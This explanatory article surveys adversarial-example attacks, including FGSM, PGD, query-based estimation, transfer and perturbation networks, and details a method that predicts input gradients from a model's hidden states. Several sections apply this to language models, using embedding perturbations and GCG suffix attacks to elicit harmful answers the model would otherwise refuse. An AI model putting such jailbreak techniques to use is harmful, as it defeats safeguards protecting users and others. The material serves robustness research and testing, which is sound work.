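# Adversarial examples from predicted gradients, and how they compare with the fast gradient sign method

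## Adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method and the cost of a gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then gives it a different label, although a person sees no difference. Researchers make adversarial examples mostly to test models, and some also train models on them, hoping to make the models harder to fool. The best-known quick method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs one calculation of the input gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a small change in each part of the input. For a large model, this takes about as much computation as running the model once. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues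 (2026) proposed predicting the gradient instead, from numbers that the model produces anyway. Whether a prediction can replace the gradient depends on how an attack uses the gradient.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label, and they found one for every image they tried. One of their tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, each with 784 pixels valued between 0 and 1. For a small network with two hidden layers, changes with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about five times as strong caused errors on only 5% of the images. The harm to accuracy therefore depends mostly on the direction of the change, which an attacker has to find.

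### How large a change is allowed

Any claim about adversarial examples needs a limit on how much the attacker may change the input, since an attacker with no limit could replace the image with another one. The limit is usually written ε (epsilon), and there are two common ways to measure the change. Under a largest-coordinate limit, no single number in the input may change by more than ε. Under a Euclidean limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε.

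These limits allow different perturbations. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.25 gives a perturbation with a largest coordinate of 0.25 and a Euclidean length of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Changing one pixel by 0.5 exceeds a limit of 0.25 on the largest coordinate, but the Euclidean length is only 0.5, a fourteenth of the previous length. An attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs for which the attack reaches its goal) therefore means little without both ε and the way the perturbation's size is measured.

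### What the attacker knows

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, divide attackers in the usual way, by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients with them, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. FGSM in its original form is a white-box attack, so it can be used by developers testing their own models and by anyone who downloads a model with published weights.

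Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular output the attacker wants, such as a given label.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues found their perturbations with a general-purpose optimisation routine, which is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, and the derivation is short. Write J(x) for the model's loss on input x, that is, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. Write g for the gradient of J with respect to x, and η for the change the attacker will add. For small changes, calculus gives the first-order approximation

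J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while every ηᵢ stays between −ε and +ε. Each term depends on its own coordinate only, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and goes all the way to the limit. This gives FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ, and no other permitted change gives a larger rise under this approximation. A targeted attack computes the step from the loss for the label the attacker wants and subtracts it. Equivalently, it can compute the step from a score that measures support for the wanted output and add it.

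The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient's coordinates. A pixel with a tiny derivative therefore moves as far as a pixel with a huge one, and any vector with the same signs as g would produce the same adversarial example.

A classifier with four inputs can illustrate this numerically. It computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ and predicts class A when s is positive and class B otherwise. The probability it assigns to class A is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), as in logistic regression, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The input below belongs to class A, and ε is 0.2.

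| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Input x | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.354 | 0.709 | −0.177 | −0.532 |
| FGSM step | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| New input x′ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The original score is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.6, so the classifier correctly chooses A with probability 0.65. After the step, the score is 0.3 − 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.4, and the classifier chooses B. The loss rises from 0.44 to 0.91. The first-order approximation gives a rise of 0.35 instead of the true 0.48, but the step is still the best one available, because the loss always grows as the score falls and no step within the limit lowers this score by more than 1.0. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression in general, where FGSM is exact.

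That fall of 1.0 is ε times the number of inputs times the average absolute weight, or 0.2 × 4 × 1.25. With 784 inputs and weights of the same average size, an ε of about 0.001 would lower the score by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples mainly by the way many changes, each too small to notice, add up when they all push the score in the same direction. The changes in random noise push it in both directions and mostly cancel out.

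The method worked in their experiments. A logistic regression model that told threes from sevens in MNIST with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. A maxout network (a type of neural network built from piecewise-linear units) misclassified 89.4% of them at the same ε. A change of 0.25 is visible, but they argue that MNIST images are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read the altered digits easily. On ordinary photographs, they fooled a large classifier with an ε of 0.007.

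The broader claim, that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measures how often a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line through the input, and finds that the switches are denser along the FGSM direction than along random directions. A linear explanation would lead one to expect the opposite. FGSM can still work, because it needs the gradient's signs to give a direction that increases the loss, but it does not need the loss to change linearly over the whole step.

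### Variations on the step

If the limit is on Euclidean length, the best step under the same approximation goes along the gradient itself:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's Euclidean length. Ciosek and colleagues call this the fast gradient method (FGM), and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient L2". In the example above, the FGSM step has a Euclidean length of 0.4. An FGM step of that length lowers the score by 1.10 instead of 1.0, but it moves the second coordinate by 0.29, which the largest-coordinate limit forbids. FGM also keeps the relative sizes of the coordinates that FGSM throws away, so errors in those sizes can hurt it where they would leave FGSM untouched.

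In FGSM with a random start, the attacker first moves to a random point within the limit ε, computes the gradient there and takes a signed step. The attacker then clips any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value. This still takes one gradient per example.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

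xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the gradient at the current point xₜ, α is a step size, usually smaller than ε, and Π brings the result back inside the allowed region. For a largest-coordinate limit, Π is the same clipping as before. On the four-input classifier PGD would be a waste, since the signs never change and the attack ends at the very point FGSM reached in one go. On a deep network the gradient changes along the way. Mądry and colleagues even found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original input, and the agreement with that first gradient weakened as the perturbations grew.

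They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and got final losses that clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. The conjecture remains unproven, but it helps to explain why PGD became the usual benchmark for one-step attacks. PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

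### What a gradient costs

A neural network computes its output in a forward pass. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. To get a gradient, the software makes a backward pass (backpropagation), which starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and works back through the layers with the chain rule. The result is the exact gradient, up to rounding.

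Nearly all the arithmetic is in the matrix products, so the other operations can be ignored. Take a layer that computes Y = XW, where X is the input and W the weights. In the backward pass, the derivative with respect to X is the product of the derivative with respect to Y and the transpose of W, and it is needed to continue to the layer below. The derivative with respect to W is the product of the transpose of X and the derivative with respect to Y, and it is needed only for training. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, count the same amount of arithmetic for each of these products as for the forward one. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, gives the same split, with two operations per weight and token for each of the three products.

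Computing the input gradient alone takes about as much compute as the forward pass, and computing the weight gradients takes about as much again. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, found that a backward pass typically takes twice as much compute as a forward pass when training deep networks. This familiar rule includes the weight gradients. An attacker can leave them out, though common software computes them unless the programmer switches them off.

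The figure of "about one" is slightly low for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply pairs of matrices that both depend on the input, so an attacker needs the derivatives with respect to both. By the operation counts of Chen and colleagues, these products account for just over 1% of a layer's forward computation at 300 tokens in a model of the width of Llama-2-7B (4,096 numbers per token), so the surplus is negligible for ordinary prompts. Memory can matter more, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. If the software discards them to save space, it has to recompute them, which takes roughly another forward pass.

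For a model with 7 billion weights and a prompt of 100 tokens, the forward pass takes about 1.4 trillion operations, and an FGSM example takes about 2.8 trillion in total. An attack that dropped the backward pass and kept everything else would use half as many operations as FGSM, or a third as many as FGSM code that also computes weight gradients. Any larger saving would require another change, such as shortening the forward pass too.

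None of this is a burden for a single example, but a robustness test may cover many inputs at several values of ε and be repeated for each new version of a model. Adversarial training needs even more examples because it makes new ones as the weights change, so 100 passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images require six million. Ciosek and colleagues timed exact-gradient attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, and produced 6.3 perturbed inputs a second with FGSM and 0.6 with ten steps of PGD. At those rates, a million inputs would take 44 hours with FGSM and about 19 days with PGD.

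### What there is to perturb in a language model

A pixel's value can change by 0.2, but text can't be changed by small amounts because language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary with nothing halfway between two of them. However, the model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand real numbers, and everything after that is continuous. One can therefore take the gradient of a score with respect to the embeddings and apply FGSM or PGD exactly as for an image.

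Such an embedding-level attack produces embeddings that generally match no token, so an attacker can't submit them through an interface that accepts only text. The attacker has to run the model and overwrite the embeddings directly. The limit ε also loses some of its meaning, because people don't look at embeddings and "too small to notice" has no obvious counterpart. In their main experiments, Ciosek and colleagues perturb embeddings to get a harmful answer where the model would otherwise refuse. They acknowledge that these perturbations can't be used directly as token attacks. The perturbations are better understood as a test of how the model behaves close to a given prompt.

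A token-level attack has to end in actual text. Swapping one token for another is a jump across embedding space, and the first-order approximation may be poor over that distance, so the gradient can only be used to identify promising replacements. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack of this kind that Ciosek and colleagues use, selects candidate replacements using the gradient, runs the model on them and chooses by the measured loss. A bad candidate wastes some forward passes, whereas a wrong sign in FGSM goes straight into the finished example. The forward passes on candidates also take up much of GCG's running time, and computing the gradient faster does not shorten them.

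## Ways to replace the exact gradient

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a vector with mostly the right signs, called a surrogate gradient, can replace the exact gradient. Researchers have found several ways to get a surrogate, and some methods skip the gradient and produce the perturbation directly. Most of this work is years older than the proposal to predict gradients from hidden states. Much of it was meant for attacking models whose weights the attacker couldn't see, and it often took far more computation than the backward pass would have. Ciosek and colleagues instead assume that the attacker has the weights and wants to save time.

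One forward pass through the attacked model is a convenient unit of compute. An FGSM example takes the equivalent of about two, and ten steps of PGD take about twenty. Some replacements also require work beforehand, such as training another network, but the attacker does this once and reuses the result for all later examples. Nearly all the success rates below date from 2017 to 2022 and concern image classifiers that are now small or old. They allow comparisons within an experiment but are a poor guide to how the same methods would do against current models.

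### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can only submit inputs and read scores can still measure how the score changes. For coordinate i, the finite-difference formula is

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where f is the score or loss, h is a small number, and eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The error shrinks with the square of h until rounding gets in the way.

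Estimating each coordinate of the gradient takes two forward passes. In *ZOO* (zeroth-order optimisation), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated the total for Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its input has 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, so one full gradient takes 536,406 forward passes. At ten milliseconds each, these take about an hour and a half, whereas backpropagation computes the gradient in about the time of one more forward pass.

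In each round, ZOO therefore picks 128 coordinates, estimates only their derivatives and updates only those coordinates. For large images, it also searches for a perturbation of only 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust. With a cap of 1,500 rounds, or about 20 minutes per image, it fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images in an untargeted attack. The cap amounts to 384,000 forward passes per image, fewer than it would take to estimate one full gradient. A strong attack with exact gradients fooled the model on all 150 images, with perturbations about a third as long.

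Random directions are cheaper. Instead of changing one coordinate at a time, the attacker draws a random vector v, measures the slope along it and multiplies the result by v:

g ≈ average over draws of { [f(x + h·v) − f(x − h·v)] / 2h } · v

Natural evolution strategies (NES) draw v from a Gaussian distribution. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) usually sets each coordinate of v to +1 or −1 at random.

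For example, the score of the four-input classifier from the previous section has derivatives 1.0, −2.0, 0.5 and 1.5. If the first draw is v = (1, −1, 1, 1), the slope along v is 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 5, and the estimate is (5, −5, 5, 5). If the second draw is (1, 1, 1, −1), the slope is −2 and the estimate is (−2, −2, −2, 2), with two of the four signs wrong. The average of the two estimates is (1.5, −3.5, 1.5, 3.5), which has all the signs right after four forward passes instead of eight, though these draws were lucky. With hundreds of thousands of coordinates, one direction carries very little information about any single coordinate, so the attacker has to average over many directions.

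In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used NES gradient estimates in PGD for targeted attacks on Inception-v3, changing each input coordinate by at most 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is more than 500 times the roughly twenty forward passes that ten-step PGD takes. The median attack would have cost about $22 at the price they quote for one commercial image classifier ($2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500). The median rose to 49,624 queries when the classifier returned only its top label and that label's probability, and to 2.7 million when it returned only the label.

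SPSA needs two forward passes for every direction at every step. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe it as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based methods. They used it mainly against defences that leave an attacker no useful gradient. As a check, they also ran it on an adversarially trained classifier whose gradients they had no reason to distrust. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Estimating the gradient from queries lets an attacker work without access to the real one, but it is much slower, and an attacker who already has a usable gradient gains almost nothing from it.

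### The gradient of another model

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which is called transferability. An attacker can therefore compute an exact gradient on a substitute model and submit the resulting example to the target. In the best-known version, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker queries the target and trains the substitute to reproduce its outputs. Each example then takes one forward and one backward pass through the substitute, without further queries to the target. If the substitute is much smaller than the target, this takes less computation than running FGSM on the target.

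Chen and colleagues ran this attack as a baseline for ZOO. On MNIST, training the substitute took about six minutes, and each FGSM example then took 0.002 seconds. The examples fooled the target in 40.6% of untargeted attacks and 7.5% of targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the rates were 76.1% and 11.5%. ZOO reached 100% in untargeted attacks on both datasets and at least 96.8% in targeted ones. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their conditions favoured the substitute attack, because the substitute had the same architecture as the target and FGSM used a large ε of 0.4.

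ZOO loses its advantage when attacks are compared by successes per second. At 0.002 seconds per attempt, a 40.6% success rate gives about 200 successful untargeted attacks a second on MNIST, while ZOO needed 83 seconds for one. A weak attack can be the better choice for someone who has plenty of inputs and doesn't care which attacks succeed, but it is a bad choice for someone who needs to know whether one particular input can be attacked.

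The gap between untargeted and targeted rates probably exists because a targeted attack requires more similarity between the two models. An untargeted attack only has to lower support for the correct class in both models, and many directions do that. For a targeted attack, roughly the same direction must lead to the same wrong class in both models.

How well adversarial examples transfer depends on how similar the models are, which can be hard to judge. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that places a denoising network in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The defended system kept an accuracy of 75% on adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone, while PGD through both networks reduced its accuracy to 0%. The classifier's gradients were almost useless for attacking the defended system, even though that system contained the same classifier with identical weights.

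A few queries to the target can make up for much of this. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, search in directions taken from the substitute's gradients and use queries to the target to guide the search. With one standard ImageNet classifier (ResNet-152) as the substitute and another (VGG-16) as the target, untargeted attacks succeeded 99.9% of the time with a median of six queries. The NES attack's 11,550 queries aren't directly comparable, because that attack was targeted and on a different network, but the saving is plainly large. Greedy Coordinate Gradient similarly uses a rough gradient to suggest changes and the true loss to choose among them.

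Even six queries take more computation than FGSM's two forward passes, not counting the passes through the substitute. If the attacker has full access to the target, transferring examples saves time only if the substitute is small and the attacker uses its examples without checking them.

### Networks that output the perturbation

An attacker can also train a network to do the whole job. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks that take an image and return an adversarial version of it. The training loss has two parts:

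β · (distance between the new image and the original) + (distance between the target's output on the new image and the desired output)

To get the desired output, Baluja and Fischer take the target's probabilities for the original image, raise the wanted class to 1.5 times the current maximum, and rescale. The other classes keep their order, which encourages small changes. The gradient of the loss passes through the target, whose weights stay fixed, and into the network being trained. Training therefore needs many exact gradients, although they mention that a version with only query access is possible. After training, an attack takes one forward pass through the new network and doesn't use the target. They note that this is faster than FGSM as long as the new network is not much larger than the target. For a large ImageNet classifier, training the new network took hours, compared with weeks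 for the classifier itself.

On MNIST, they trained a separate network for each of the ten digits an attacker might want the classifier to output. The average success rate was between 62% and 69%, depending on the architecture, when β was 0.01, and between 89% and 96% when β was 0.001. A lower β penalizes changes to the image less, so the altered digits look less like the originals. Because β doesn't set a firm limit on the change, these rates can't be compared with FGSM's at a given ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that Hayes and Danezis also trained a network of this kind, for black-box attacks, and that it cut a classifier's accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77% on MNIST and from 91.4% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10.

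An attack network of this kind works much less well on classifiers that weren't used to train it. One set of networks from Baluja and Fischer succeeded 82.5% of the time against the classifier used in training. Against a classifier with the same architecture but different initial weights, success dropped to 15.7%, and on three other architectures it ranged from 7.7% to 28.9%. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rates on two classifiers not used in training to 34.7% and 64.1%. An attacker who wants a high success rate still has to train a network for each target model, and possibly retrain it after each update.

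Giving the networks the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer as an extra input did not consistently improve their success. At a middle value of β, success for the three architectures went from 84.1%, 77.7% and 82.5% to 81.4%, 78.9% and 81.0%. The extra input did help the networks keep the original class in second place. The small gain is unsurprising because the classifier computes its activations from the same image, so they contain no new information. They are useful to an attacker because the classifier has already computed them, so a much simpler map may be enough.

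A network that outputs perturbations directly is trained to succeed against the target, so it can learn perturbations that work better than a single gradient step. But the attacker has to fix the goal and the size of the change before training. A predicted gradient works with any ε, and the attacker can use it in FGSM, FGM or PGD.

### One perturbation for every input

The attack that needs the least computation per image adds the same perturbation to every image. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single "universal" perturbation makes a classifier mislabel most natural images. Finding the perturbation requires a search over a set of images, but each attack after that takes only one addition per coordinate, with no pass through any network.

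A gradient predictor produces this attack if its output doesn't depend on its input. The predictor of Ciosek and colleagues has the form Ah + b, where h is a hidden state, A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If h contained nothing useful about the gradient, the least-squares fit would set A to zero and b to the average gradient, and FGSM would add ε · sign(b) to every input. This fixed perturbation might still succeed often. In the four-input classifier, the derivatives of the score are the same everywhere, so a fixed perturbation does exactly as well as FGSM with the exact gradient on all inputs of class A.

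A good success rate is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has learned how the gradient varies from input to input. The relevant baseline is the same attack using only the average gradient. Random perturbations are easier to beat because they lack even the average direction.

Learned attackers sometimes collapse in this way. Baluja and Fischer trained a network to make an ImageNet classifier label photographs as soccer balls, and the network added roughly the same faint piece of a soccer ball to every photograph. This fooled the classifier on some images but did not change its answer on others.

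### Predicting the gradient itself

Gradient prediction began as a way to speed up training. Ordinarily, a layer can't update its weights until the forward pass has finished and the backward pass has returned to that layer. Jaderberg and colleagues proposed synthetic gradients in 2017 to remove this wait. A small additional model uses a layer's activations to predict the gradient with respect to them, and the layer updates its weights with the prediction. Ciosek and colleagues present their attack as an adaptation of this idea that predicts the gradient with respect to the input instead.

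Gradients are easier to predict for an attack than for training in one respect. The attacked model's weights are fixed, so one fit can be used for every later example, whereas in training the correct gradient keeps changing with the weights. But FGSM takes only one step, so it can't correct a bad prediction, while training takes many small steps and later ones can repair the damage.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had already used gradient prediction for black-box attacks in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*. They compute exact input gradients for 10,000 images using several classifiers to which they have full access. They then train a network that maps an image to a gradient of the same size, with squared error as the loss.

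Since the gradients of different classifiers differ, they treat each classifier as a separate task. In each round, a copy of the network takes one or more training steps on a few examples from one classifier, and this gives adjusted weights θᵢ for classifier i. The shared weights θ then move a fraction c of the way towards the average of the adjusted ones:

θ ← θ + c · (average of θᵢ − θ)

This is a form of meta-learning, which here means finding starting weights that adapt quickly to a new classifier.

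The attack on an unseen target takes many steps. Every third or fifth step, Du and colleagues select the coordinates where the last gradient was largest (500 of them for colour images), estimate the gradient there by finite differences, which takes 1,000 queries, and briefly train the network on the result. In the steps between, they use the gradient the network predicts, so they need no queries to estimate it. The table gives the success rate and average number of queries for their attack, for ZOO and for AutoZOOM, a later version of ZOO that uses fewer queries. The targets were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

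| Dataset and goal | ZOO | AutoZOOM | Meta-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%; 8,192 | 100%; 3,112 | 94%; 1,583 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%; 66,400 | 100%; 9,082 | 93%; 3,667 |
| Tiny ImageNet, untargeted | 100%; 25,344 | 100%; 9,770 | 99%; 3,268 |
| Tiny ImageNet, targeted | 60%; 88,966 | 95%; 52,174 | 54%; 12,897 |

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that the meta-attack succeeds about as often as other untargeted attacks and needs far fewer queries in the targeted setting. In the last row of the table, however, AutoZOOM succeeded on 95% of images and the meta-attack on 54%.

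Its gradients were also rough. Du and colleagues compared them with exact gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In untargeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the average was 0.356, close to the 0.395 that ZOO reached with about eight times as many queries. In targeted attacks, it was 0.225, compared with 0.363 for ZOO. An attack with many steps can evidently succeed even if the direction of each step is poor.

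It is less clear how much of the result comes from prediction, because a network with random starting weights and the same corrections during the attack also succeeded on many images. Meta-training raised success by 7% on average, shortened the perturbations by 16% and reduced queries by 30%, but much of the success evidently came from the corrections.

In a further test on MNIST, a network trained on the gradients of a single other classifier needed 1,899 queries per image, more than the 1,721 needed with random starting weights, although it succeeded on every image and the random start succeeded on 91.2%. The meta-trained network needed 1,103 queries, but the paper's main results give 749 for what appears to be the same setting, so the exact figure is uncertain. Training on one model's gradients therefore helped little in predicting another's.

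Ciosek and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fitting their predictor, a linear map from hidden states, to exact gradients of the attacked model itself. They make no corrections during the attack. Fitting took 159 to 260 seconds in one experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, and they calculate that the attacker recovers that time after 1,280 to 2,113 examples. Changing the model, layer, objective or kind of prompt may require a new fit.

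### A small copy of the target

Distillation is difficult to classify as transfer or prediction. An attacker trains a small "student" model to reproduce the target's outputs, then runs FGSM on the student. This is transfer, because the training fits the target's outputs and only indirectly its gradients. It resembles prediction in that the attacker trains a model on the target and gets an approximation to the target's gradient that takes little compute to obtain.

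A student model can match a target's outputs closely without matching its gradients. Suppose the target has a single input and the score f(x) = x, whose derivative is 1 everywhere, and the student computes x + 0.01 · sin(1000x). The student's output is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its derivative is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. The derivative has the wrong sign at about 47% of points, so it predicts the sign barely better than chance, and an attacker who checked only the outputs would miss this. Real students are unlikely to oscillate like this, but the example shows that accurate outputs don't guarantee accurate gradients. A gradient predictor fits the gradient directly, and its owner can test it on exact gradients held back from the fit.

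Distillation can work with the target's outputs alone, while fitting a predictor requires exact gradients or good estimates of them. The two approaches become less distinct if the attacker trains the student to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. They still differ in that the student always provides the true gradient of some function, and computing that gradient takes a backward pass through the student.

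Speed doesn't settle the choice between a distilled student and a gradient predictor. A student with a tenth of the target's weights would need about a fifth of the compute of one target forward pass to run both its forward and backward passes, or a tenth of the compute of FGSM on the target. For attacks on a language model's embeddings, the student would also have to accept the same embeddings as the target. If it does, it is a serious alternative to a gradient predictor, and a fair comparison would give both methods the same time per example and the same preparation time.

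The table below compares the methods by what they require. Costs per example are in forward passes through the target unless it states otherwise.

| Method | Access to the target | Cost per example | Cost beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the exact gradient | Weights | About 2 | None |
| Query estimation | Scores | Median of 11,550 for targeted NES attacks (Ilyas and colleagues) | None |
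| Transfer from a substitute | None during the attack | Forward and backward pass through the substitute | Training a substitute, or none if a suitable model exists |
| Transfer guided by queries | Scores | Median of 6, plus passes through the substitute (Lord and colleagues) | As for transfer |
| Perturbation network | Usually weights, during training only | One forward pass through the new network | Training for each target and goal; hours for an ImageNet classifier (Baluja and Fischer) |
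| Universal perturbation | During the search only | One addition per coordinate | Search over a set of inputs |
| Meta-attack | Scores | 1,583 to 3,268 on average for the untargeted attacks in the table above (Du and colleagues) | Exact gradients from several other models, and training |
| Gradient predicted from hidden states | Weights | At most about 1, plus a linear map | Exact gradients from the target and a linear fit; 159 to 260 seconds in one case (Ciosek and colleagues) |

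## Predicting the gradient from hidden states

Ciosek and colleagues predict the gradient as Ah + b, where h is a hidden state, the list of activations at one layer during the forward pass. A language model has one hidden state per token at each layer. In the embedding-level attack, they predict the gradient at each token from the hidden state at that token, using the same A and b for all tokens.

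### Fitting the map

The fit requires a set of training prompts and a score that the attack will later try to raise. For embedding-level attacks, the score is the target's logit, which is the number that the model converts into the probability of the wanted output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward on each training prompt. For each token, store the hidden state at the chosen layer and the exact gradient of the score with respect to that token's embedding.
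2. Divide each gradient by its Euclidean length, which leaves only its direction.
3. Move the embeddings by several FGSM steps and store new pairs of states and gradients after each step. Pairs from step k get the weight γᵏ, so if γ is below 1, they count less the further they are from the original prompt.
4. Standardise the hidden states: subtract each coordinate's mean over all stored pairs and divide by its standard deviation.
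5. Find A and b by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

The regression minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · ‖uᵢ − Ahᵢ − b‖² + λ · (sum of the squared coefficients)

where uᵢ is a unit-length gradient, hᵢ is the standardised state that belongs to it, wᵢ is the pair's weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. There is a closed-form solution, so the attacker doesn't have to train anything iteratively. Let each row of a matrix X contain one state followed by a 1, let the rows of U contain the unit gradients, and let D have the weights on its diagonal. If the penalty also covers b, the solution is

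W = (XᵀDX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀDU

where W contains the transpose of A, with b as its last row. The matrix to invert has one row per coordinate of the hidden state, plus one. For a model as wide as Llama-2-7B, that is 4,097 rows, however many pairs the attacker has stored. The penalty helps when some coordinates of the hidden state nearly duplicate others. Plain least squares can then give them huge coefficients of opposite sign, which fit the training prompts well and new prompts badly.

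Scaling the gradients to unit length keeps prompts with large gradients from dominating the fit. It doesn't affect FGSM, which doesn't use the gradient's length, or GCG, which ranks the candidate tokens separately at each position. But it removes information that FGM uses, the relative lengths of the gradients at different tokens. If the exact gradient is ten times as long at one token as at another, FGM moves the first token's embedding ten times as far, whereas even perfectly predicted unit gradients would move both equally.

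The pairs from perturbed inputs enlarge the training set and cover points that a multi-step attack will visit. For token-level attacks, Ciosek and colleagues collected the intermediate texts from GCG runs on 80 prompts and added copies with one token changed at random, which gave 16,640 training examples. Examples from the same prompt are closely related, so they provide much less information than 16,640 separate prompts would.

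### Attacking with an early exit

To attack a new prompt, the attacker runs the model only up to the chosen layer, reads off h, and computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(Ah + b)

The attack exits early, so the layers after the chosen one never run. If the chosen layer is a third of the way through the network, the attack takes a third of a forward pass. FGSM takes the equivalent of two forward passes, so the attack needs about a sixth as many operations. The linear map A adds little computation. At the width of Llama-2-7B, it has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million, which is about 0.24% of the number of weights in the model.

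PGD with predicted gradients repeats the calculation at each step, using a new partial forward pass from the current point. In the token-level attack, the attacker may change only the suffix, a stretch of text at the end of the prompt. The predictor joins the hidden states of all the suffix tokens into one vector and predicts all their gradients together. The rest of GCG stays the same.

A deeper layer takes longer to reach and contains no more information about the input than an earlier one, but the layers in between may turn that information into a form that a linear map can use.

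### What the hidden state leaves out

A fitted predictor is specific to its model, layer and score, and to the distribution of prompts and targets used to fit it. The restrictions on prompts and targets relate to what a hidden state can contain.

The hidden state depends only on the prompt, but the gradient also depends on which output the attacker wants. If a classifier has two classes, with score s for one and −s for the other, the gradients for the two targets are opposites. If half the training pairs have each target and the prompts are otherwise alike, the best prediction for every hidden state is zero. Fitting a separate predictor for each target avoids this. In the token-level experiments, all prompts have the same target, so the predictor's parameters A and b can account for its effect. Ciosek and colleagues do not claim that the predictor can infer an arbitrary change of target from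 an early hidden state.

The order of the tokens also restricts what the predictor can learn. Most models that generate text are causal, which means the state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. But the gradient at a token depends on later tokens too, because the score comes from the end of the text. Suppose a prompt has two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers x₁ and x₂, and the score is x₁ · x₂. The gradient at the first token is x₂, but the state there depends only on x₁. If x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability whatever x₁ is, the best prediction is zero. If x₂ is instead +1 in 90% of prompts and −1 in the rest, the best prediction is 0.8, which has the right sign 90% of the time.

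A predictor can therefore work well despite the missing information if the prompts are similar enough. For example, chat models usually receive the same closing markers after every prompt, so part of what follows a token is always the same. The problem doesn't affect the final token of the prompt, whose state can depend on the whole prompt. Joining the suffix states also helps in the token-level attack, because the prediction for an early suffix token can then use the states of later ones.

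### From wide networks to a linear formula

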